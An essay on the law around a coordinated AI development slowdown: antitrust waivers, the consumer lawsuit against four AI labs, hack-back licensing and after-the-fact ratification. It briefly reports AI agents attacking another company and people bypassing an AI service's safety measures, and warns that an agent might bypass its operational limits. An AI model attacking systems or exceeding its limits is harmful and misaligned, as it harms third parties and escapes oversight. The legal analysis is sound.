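In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, acknowledging an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Such a request is the safest joint action open to rivals, because under a doctrine dating from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors who genuinely lobby the government together do not break antitrust law, even if they ask for something that would reduce competition.

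Dario Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight's summary, his two reasons were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors too fast for safety research to keep up, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic committed to the first of his three proposed steps, embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. A company can take this step without coordinating with anyone.

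The antitrust problem arises in the second step, in which developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, it would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could continue building or selling it. Developers could also limit the computing power they use in training, the structure of their training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to non-democratic governments, with international inspections.

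These limits differ in legal risk. A safety check that applies to every model resembles the codes the Supreme Court discussed in *Allied Tube*. A cap on computing power is closer to a production quota, because computing power is one of the main inputs to a more capable model.

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a passage quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government need not take part in discussions between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would be too narrow for his second step, because it would protect executives while they discussed a cap on computing power but might not protect them once they agreed on one. Elsewhere in the essay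 he wrote more generally of waiving antitrust restrictions, so he may have wanted waivers for agreements as well.

On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had since asked for more, approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### Do developers need a waiver?

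OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but wrote that the company need not wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to talk about safety.

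Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar views from several current and former antitrust officials. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division before Woodward, said that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

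Everyone in this group is probably right about sharing information. If Google finds a way to make its model reveal how to culture a virus, it can warn Anthropic to check for the same flaw. But Lehane and Kanter were talking about cooperation on safety, and none of these statements establishes that the two companies may agree to delay their next models, which is the kind of cooperation Amodei needs permission for.

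Kanter also said that AI firms do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. This is persuasive if the danger comes from a defect in a company's own product, which the company can fix itself. But it doesn't address the argument about racing, because a developer might make its own product safe and still fear that competition will push someone else to build a dangerous one.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, criticized the companies' motives. Speaking personally at Georgetown University three days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out, and later called the combination "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not write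 the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Lawmakers also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The critics may be right about the effect, depending on what the developers agree to. If the limits applied only to models more capable than any now on sale, smaller firms could use the pause to catch up, and the leaders would lose some of their lead. If every developer had to buy expensive certificates before training a large model, the leaders could afford them but a start-up might not. A pause would also save the leading companies a lot of money, since none would have to fund the next training run just to keep up with the others. Gomez has an interest as a competitor,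 but his complaint is about who writes the rules, so it would stand even if the leaders were sincere.

Some senators were more sympathetic. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the draft of the annual defence policy bill. Congress had not enacted any exemption when consumers sued the developers in September, so the draft gave the developers no legal protection.

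### The consumers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying US subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages and an injunction.

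The plaintiffs say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is the lesson of the engineers' case. They accept that any of the companies may slow down alone, and Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the supportive replies from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptances. They say the employees' letter in July shows the coordination taking shape. They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

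This evidence may not be enough to prove an illegal agreement. An agreement can be illegal even if it is public, but the companies must have agreed to do something, and endorsing an essay is much less than promising to cap computing power. The employees' letter is even weaker evidence of a conspiracy, since it asked the government to act. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and it will be hard to value improvements that a chatbot might have had. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work could help them more than the essay, because it describes contact between the companies. If the court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand documents about what the companies discussed.

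Stan explains that the plaintiffs also present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. Courts should be cautious about the first inference. A company that asks whether a plan is lawful is behaving better than one that keeps quiet, and fewer companies will ask if asking becomes evidence of guilt.

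The court has not yet reached these questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in a filing (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

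### Five ways to give permission

Developers who want certainty could seek permission from Congress, the President or the antitrust agencies. These forms of permission differ mainly in how much they protect developers against anyone other than the body that grants them.

| Form of permission | Who is bound | Who can still sue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute compelling a pause | Every developer the statute covers | Anyone harmed by a private agreement that goes beyond the statute | Repeal, an expiry date or a successful court challenge |
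| Statutory exemption | Courts, enforcers and private plaintiffs; developers remain free not to take part | Anyone harmed by conduct outside the exemption | Repeal or an expiry date |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Developers that sign, on the agreement's terms | Anyone, but signatories have a defence if they kept to the agreement and the law | After five years unless officials renew it, or earlier if they withdraw approval |
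| Agency guidance | Nobody; it describes how the agencies expect to enforce the law | Customers, competitors and states; the agencies can also change their minds | The agencies withdraw or replace it |
| Business review letter | Nobody; the Justice Department states its present intention | Customers, competitors, states and the FTC | The Department withdraws it or decides to sue |

#### A statute that compels the pause

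A compulsory pause would bind developers who would never volunteer, and would leave the decision to an elected legislature, but no such federal statute exists. In October 2026 Anthropic was promoting a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Halting that model would not by itself stop rivals from developing similar ones, whereas Alaga and Schuett's fourth version would.

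A state could first authorize the agreement. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid restraints on competition that a state itself imposes. If private companies carry out the restraint, the state must clearly express its policy and actively supervise them. California therefore could not protect developers from the Act just by announcing that they may agree on whatever pace they like.

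#### A statutory exemption

Congress has exempted safety cooperation from antitrust law before, but it has been careful to exclude agreements like a pause. In 1998 it temporarily exempted companies working together on the "year 2000" computer fault. That exemption did not cover agreements to fix prices or output, and it expired in July 2001. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats but not about future competitive planning, which would very likely include a schedule of model releases.

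That act's exemption was temporary and lapsed at the end of September 2025. In November, Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. A pacing agreement that relied on a similar exemption could become illegal during a pause because of an unrelated budget dispute.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which is in force and has no expiry date, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. Members who notify the government of their venture risk only actual damages rather than triple damages. These protections would suit a joint laboratory for safety research. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information, so it would not normally cover a promise not to train a larger model.

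#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements that help national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February involved a different part of the act.

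The President or a delegate must first find a possible direct threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. Officials chair the meetings and keep a full transcript. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must then find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the resulting agreement have a defence under federal and state antitrust law, unless a plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

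In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used this power to approve an agreement that let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, whereas a pacing agreement would hold a product back. The statute does not rule out a pacing agreement, but a court might question whether Congress intended to allow one.

Section 708 comes closest of the existing routes to what Amodei wants, because it can protect both the discussions and the resulting agreement. A public official would also be present, which partly answers Gomez. The main obstacle is political. The President would have to regard uncontrolled AI development as a possible threat to national defence, and Tom's Hardware quotes Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The Attorney General would also have to consult Ferguson, who has already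 expressed his suspicions.

#### Agency guidance

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that companies sharing technical cybersecurity information, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if they designed the exchange properly. Woodward has alluded to this statement as a model for AI, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. A similar statement about AI could settle most of what Lehane described.

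The 2014 statement helps much less with a slowdown. It distinguished technical information from commercially sensitive information such as prices, output and strategic plans, and the timing of a new model belongs in the second group. According to Mondaq's analysis, the statement does not necessarily resolve questions about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The agencies could issue new guidance, and Felstead suggests that they explain when they would judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason. Such guidance would help a company's lawyers, but a judge in a consumer lawsuit could disagree with it.

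The two agencies can also withdraw their guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in place since 2000, without issuing a replacement. They have since opened a public inquiry into what should come next, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work between AI laboratories.

#### A business review letter

Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies can describe a plan fully before carrying it out, and the Department will say whether it currently intends to sue. In 2020 the Department promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days, and it told medical suppliers within that time that it would not challenge their plans to work together. A similar deadline would make the procedure practical for developers responding to a newly discovered danger.

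A favourable letter would reassure executives worried about prison. According to its rules, the Department has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared in such a letter when the companies had disclosed everything. It may still bring other cases if it later decides that the public interest requires them. The letter does not stop anyone else from suing, so it would not have protected the four developers from the class action.

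The Justice Department can also withdraw a letter long after issuing it, as it did in 2026 with a letter from 1987. Companies have no right to keep a letter, even if they have organised their business around it. For developers, the risk would be greatest after a change of administration, when new officials might take a different view of a pause already under way. A careful agreement would say what happens if the Department withdraws the letter, for example by releasing every member from its promises that day.

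### What an American waiver would not cover

Permission from the US government would not protect developers from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development. If an agreement affects competition in the European market, the European Commission can fine a company that joined it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, wherever the company is based.

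The Commission applied this rule to carmakers in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. For more than five years, the companies avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, for instance, and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

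This was the first time the Commission had punished companies for a cartel that restricted only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets. AI developers could point out that their purpose is different, since a pause would hold back a dangerous product and the carmakers held back a cleaner one. But the carmakers' case shows that the Commission will treat an agreement to develop technology more slowly as a cartel, and it would not have to find that prices had risen.

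The Commission also told the carmakers that it was acceptable to standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank and to jointly develop software for dosing the fluid. American officials draw a similar line between technical cooperation and decisions about how fast to compete.

European law gives developers one argument that is stronger than its American equivalent. Under Article 101(3), an otherwise prohibited agreement is lawful if it brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used the corresponding provision of an earlier treaty to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The Commission accepted the environmental benefits to society as part of the justification.

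An agreement to withhold models that fail a safety test looks similar to the washing machine agreement. A general cap on computing power looks less similar, because it would stop safe models as well as dangerous ones, and developers would struggle to show that such a broad restriction was necessary. The washing machine makers could also notify the Commission of their agreement and wait for a formal exemption. The European Union abolished that system in 2004, so developers would now have to judge for themselves whether their agreement was legal, and defend it if the Commission or a customer challenged it. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind the courts.

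## May anyone act on other people's systems in the name of safety?

Nobody may enter or alter another person's computer without permission from the owner, a statute or a court, except perhaps in an emergency, when approval could come afterwards. Of the safety measures people take on their own initiative, this is the hardest to justify without a mandate, because it can expose the data or interrupt the services of people who never agreed to it.

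An outsider also rarely knows what else depends on a system. Suppose a researcher sees an AI agent placing absurd orders for a chemical warehouse and shuts down the server it runs on. If the same server controls the warehouse's ventilation, as the owner could have warned her, she has turned a financial problem into a dangerous one.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. A separate provision covers anyone who intentionally damages a protected computer by knowingly sending code, as Cooper and Chertoff (2026) explain in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*. The Act has no general exception for good motives, which are hard to check. An intruder in a hospital's network could say he was testing its defences. Because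 Congress has legislated on the subject, someone who breaks into a laboratory to delete a dangerous model can't claim to be filling a gap in the law.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for a bribe had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, however improper his reason. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary paid account probably commits no federal crime merely by asking questions that the terms of service forbid. But the company can still close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

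### Protection for good-faith research

Owners can invite particular testers, and many companies also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states which systems any outsider may probe and how to report flaws. The policy serves as the owner's authorisation for anyone who follows its terms. Researchers run into difficulty when a company has no policy, or when the policy doesn't cover what they want to study.

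In May 2022 the US Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

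The Justice Department's policy guides prosecutors on whom to charge but doesn't make the research legal. It has no effect on civil liability under the CFAA, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. A company can generally sue if an intrusion costs it at least $5,000, and an investigation alone can cost that much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that state anti-hacking laws still apply, and some are even broader than the federal one. The department can also change its policy without asking Congress.

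AI researchers have a further problem, because the policy covers only security flaws. A chatbot that leaks other users' conversations has a security flaw, but one that gives women worse medical advice probably does not, although discovering this may matter just as much.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* ("red teaming" is testing a system by attacking it), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts for doing such work. The second would be more useful to many researchers, because without an account they can't test a model that only its developer runs.

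Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not have "sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, and they criticised Meta and Anthropic for reserving that decision for themselves. A company embarrassed by a study is a poor judge of whether it was done in good faith. Somebody still has to judge, because attackers can also call themselves researchers, but a university or an independent reviewer would be better placed to do it.

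Even a generous safe harbour covers only what the company has the right to permit. If a tester gets a model to reveal a customer's medical questions, the company's promise not to sue does not bind the customer.

Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. The closest match is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the company chooses the evaluators, so the promise doesn't protect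 a researcher it has turned away. Meta declined to sign the code.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered rewards for finding ways around their models' safeguards, but each company set its own terms.

American copyright law has changed less. It restricts getting around technical locks on software, with an exemption for security research. Researchers asked for a similar exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms.

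Belgium's legislature has gone further. Since 2023 its law has protected people who look for security flaws in a system without the owner's consent, provided they act without intent to harm and do no more than the search requires. They must promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and they need the centre's agreement before publishing. The statute gives researchers a mandate that doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill, but it too is about security flaws, so it wouldn't cover most research on how a model behaves.

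### What a court order can authorise

Courts can authorise actions that a system's owner would refuse or knows nothing about. Two American cases show how this can vary with who applies and whose computers are involved.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It accused them of using stolen credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI Service and generate harmful content, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* alleges that the content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft could sue because it was itself a victim, and it relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as well as copyright, trademark and racketeering statutes.

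The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI*. Federal rules let a judge issue a temporary order on the applicant's evidence alone if specific facts show that serious and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendants.

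A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Such orders normally direct the company that manages a web address to hand it over, so the applicant doesn't enter the defendants' own computers.

Microsoft filed its complaint under seal, and the court made it public in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The defendants therefore got no advance notice, which would have let them move their website elsewhere. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that the initial filing also helped it learn more about the group. On 27 February, Microsoft filed an amended complaint accusing four named people, in Iran, the United Kingdom,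 Hong Kong and Vietnam, who could then contest the claims.

The FBI's removal of malicious code in April 2021 was harder to justify, because the code was on victims' computers. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs organisations' email, and left web shells, malicious scripts that let them back in. The government published advice on 10 March, but according to the FBI, hundreds of American servers still had web shells at the end of the month.

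An FBI agent asked a magistrate judge in Houston for a warrant to search Exchange servers that contained web shells. The agent said most of the remaining victims were unlikely to act, because the web shells were hard to find or the owners lacked the technical ability to remove them, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Operation Remotely Removes Web Shells From Exchange Servers*. The judge had to decide whether there was probable cause for the search. A single warrant was possible because federal rules have, since 2016, allowed one magistrate judge to approve remote searches of damaged computers in many districts.

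Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021) reports that the FBI gave owners no advance notice and tried to inform them afterwards. The FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest.

The FBI had permission only to copy and delete the web shells of one early hacking group, and only until 23 April, according to NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021). The FBI did not repair the underlying flaws or look for other malicious software. In *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, the department warned owners that they might still have to do both.

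These limits are the best reason to accept the operation. Deleting a script that a criminal installed is unlikely to harm the owner, whereas installing a software update might stop the owner's email from working. The owners still had no chance to refuse, but the web shells also endangered others, since hackers could use an infected server to get further into American networks.

No private company could have obtained the FBI's warrant, because only federal officers and government lawyers can apply for one. A security firm that knew which servers were infected could have told the owners or the FBI, but it could not have cleaned the servers itself.

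A judge who hears only one side can also miss harm to people who aren't represented in court. Microsoft's 2013 action against Citadel, a network of infected computers, was criticised for harming innocent third parties, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026). A year later, a court in Nevada let Microsoft take over web addresses belonging to No-IP, a small internet company whose service some criminals were using. Many of No-IP's legitimate customers lost their connections too. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the addresses within days. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring the applicant to identify who else uses a system and to set aside money for any damage.

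The law firm Steptoe raises a different objection in *Private Sector Hackers*. It doubts that courts have the speed and technical expertise to approve effective operations, but one of its own examples suggests that they can. In 2020 a Virginia court authorised a technology company to disrupt TrickBot, a criminal network, and Steptoe says the takedown eliminated 94% of the network's servers. The objection is stronger for large numbers of routine operations, which judges would struggle to examine one at a time.

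### Should governments license private firms to strike back?

Supporters of licensing argue first that the alternatives are weak. Attackers have a sizeable advantage over defenders, according to *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work* (2023), and attacks are cheap to launch. *Delegating Hacking Back* describes ransomware victims who can do little except pay, report the crime to overburdened agencies or close down. Private firms also employ many of the people with the skills to respond.

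Members of Congress tried in 2017 and 2019 to change the CFAA so that companies could "hack back" against attackers, but neither bill got past committee. A newer bill from Senator Mike Lee would revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. The President could license private hackers to disrupt foreign threats and seize their assets (KSL, *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*). The hackers would keep a percentage of what they seized but could not target American citizens or entities. In July, Waterman (2026) reported in *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* that a Senate committee had approved a pilot scheme for private-sector hacking.

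The most practical argument against such licences is that a firm may hit the wrong target. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so the server a firm traces an attack to may belong to another victim, such as a school. Destroying the server would harm the school and barely inconvenience the attacker. Giving the firm a share of the proceeds makes this problem worse, because the firm then has a financial reason to be confident that it has found the right target. KSL notes that many of the original privateers turned to piracy, especially in peacetime.

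The consequences of a mistake can also spread beyond the firm. A foreign government whose hospital loses its records may not care whether American soldiers or American contractors were responsible, and it may retaliate against either. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for national defence 16 days after the United States announced a programme for private cyber operations in August 2026. That is weak evidence of escalation, since China had probably been preparing the revision for longer than 16 days, but the risk doesn't depend on this example.

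Government supervision reduces both dangers if officials check the evidence before each operation and know what other agencies are doing. It can't remove them, because governments also misidentify attackers, but it does make a public official answerable for the decision to attack.

### The American programme of August 2026

The Trump administration chose to supervise companies as contractors rather than license them to act independently. Its cyber strategy in March had promised to "unleash the private sector", but IR Global noted that a strategy cannot amend the CFAA. On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), which orders officials to create a programme for vetted American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminals.

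One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security run the programme. They must coordinate and give written approval before a company takes any action. Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the contract. The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. If a company finds that it has hit an American's system by mistake, it must stop and report this immediately.

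The rules on targets deal less well with escalation. The programme covers foreign groups that commit cybercrime against American interests, unless they are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" shows one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, these terms are broad enough to include criminals who receive state support. Governments use such groups partly because the connection is hard to prove, so the presumption allows operations in the doubtful cases where a state is most likely to retaliate.

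The legal basis is also uncertain. Cooper and Chertoff think the memorandum relies on section 1030(f) of the CFAA, which exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has squarely decided whether that exemption covers a private company working for an agency. If it doesn't, a company could follow the government's instructions and still break the law.

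The memorandum grants no immunity and says that it creates no enforceable rights. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it says the memorandum "purports to provide federal prosecution immunity". Cooper and Chertoff think the government would have to address immunity in a contract or side letter.

The memorandum also doesn't address state computer-crime laws, foreign laws, lawsuits by third parties or insurance. If a target's server is in Frankfurt, the US government's permission doesn't bind a German prosecutor. Contractors have some protection from injury claims under state law when they do what the government ordered, but Cooper and Chertoff warn that a recent Supreme Court decision denies it for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise.

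These gaps may determine who joins. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at companies that can operate at scale to avoid such poorly defined risks. The remaining candidates would include smaller specialists, who have less to lose and might be less able to pay for damage. A $1 million bond would cover little of the damage if an operation disabled a hospital.

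The two directors had until 11 October to establish operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still filling the leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect participating firms. The programme does not cover victims that strike back on their own initiative, and they remain subject to the CFAA.

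The same is true of an AI company that wants to disable a stranger's runaway agent. The programme couldn't authorise action against a careless start-up in Ohio, however dangerous its agent was, because the start-up isn't a foreign criminal group. Cooper and Chertoff warn that if a company uses its own AI agent in an approved operation and the agent bypasses its limits, the agent would by definition be acting outside government supervision, and the company could face significant liability for what it did.

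## When there is no time to ask, can approval come afterwards?

Approval can sometimes come afterwards, but nobody who acts first can count on it. Ratification by a legislature or a private person may spare the actor from damages or prison. If approval never comes, the actor has broken the rule and bears the consequences.

This risk arises when someone in an emergency interferes with another person's property or uses a power that belongs to a public body. A developer that pauses its own model doesn't face the risk, because it needs no permission.

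### From Locke's prerogative to Gross's open lawbreaking

The English philosopher John Locke made the classic case for acting first in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Legislators can't foresee everything, so he thought the executive should use its own judgement for the good of society until the legislature can conveniently meet. He called this power "prerogative" and thought it could override the letter of the law. In his example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but if the house next door is burning, obeying the law may let the fire destroy the whole street. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's Supreme Court similarly held that a San Francisco official who had blown up a house to stop a fire owed the owner nothing.

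Locke assumed that the people had consented to prerogative in advance and in general terms. A ruler who used it for the public good therefore needed no further approval, and a people who thought he had abused it could only revolt.

The legal scholar Oren Gross considers this too trusting. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes a model for officials who face violent crises such as terrorist attacks. An official may break a rule to avert a disaster, but she must openly admit doing so. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify what she did.

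Gross tests the model on police officers who are certain that their prisoner has hidden a bomb in a shopping centre. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, because exceptions made for a crisis tend to stay in the law after the crisis ends. He expects the officers to torture the prisoner anyway. Under his model they would then have to confess and risk prosecution, though a jury might acquit them or the legislature might grant them immunity. The prisoner might still be entitled to compensation.

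The officers' uncertainty about their fate is deliberate, since people who may go to prison for an act will hesitate unless the danger is grave. Two early American cases show that the risk was once real. President Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing to or from French ports, although Congress had authorised it to seize only those sailing to them. After Captain George Little captured a Danish ship coming from a French port, the Supreme Court held in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) that the president's order did not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. In New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order and imprisoned a judge. The judge later fined him $1,000, and Congress took 29 years to refund the money.

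The deterrent weakens if approval becomes routine. Gross concedes that the federal government now almost always pays when someone successfully sues an official for violating constitutional rights. He also takes seriously Justice Louis Brandeis's warning that when a government breaks the law, it teaches its citizens to do the same.

The model is harder to apply to an AI company because Gross wrote about officials, whom voters can remove and legislatures can impeach. A company's executives answer mainly to its investors, and a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense. A company that wants to act first and be judged afterwards would have to submit to a body that can impose a penalty large enough to matter.

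### How the law approves an act afterwards

The best-known American example of later approval by a legislature dates from the Civil War. Congress was not sitting when the war began in April 1861. President Lincoln enlarged the army and navy and spent public money without an appropriation, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and authorise spending. He also blockaded southern ports and suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review his detention.

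Lincoln told Congress on 4 July that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. He added that he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional powers, which was important because a body can't ratify what it could not have authorised.

On 6 August Congress approved Lincoln's orders concerning the army, navy and militia, and gave them the same effect as if it had authorised them beforehand. The act did not mention habeas corpus. In 1863 Congress authorised the suspension and gave officers a defence against lawsuits. If Congress had refused to approve anything, the larger army would have lacked a legal basis, and officers who had followed Lincoln's orders might have been held personally liable, as Captain Little was.

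Lincoln's conduct is a useful model because he described what he had done and asked the right body to judge it. But he had also chosen when Congress would meet, which gave him eleven weeks to act alone. By July the war was well under way, and Congress could hardly have sent the new soldiers home. Gross notes that at other times Lincoln argued that necessity itself made his measures lawful, and that later presidents have preferred this argument because it doesn't require them to seek anyone's approval.

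**Ratification in agency law** lets an employer approve a contract that an employee made on its behalf without authority. Suppose an engineer hires a security company for her employer during a cyberattack, although only the finance director may sign such contracts. If the employer learns the important facts and approves the contract, the law treats the engineer as having had authority from the start. The employer must accept the whole contract or none of it, and must decide before the delay becomes unfair to the security company. If it refuses, it isn't bound, and the engineer may have to compensate the security company for claiming authority she lacked.

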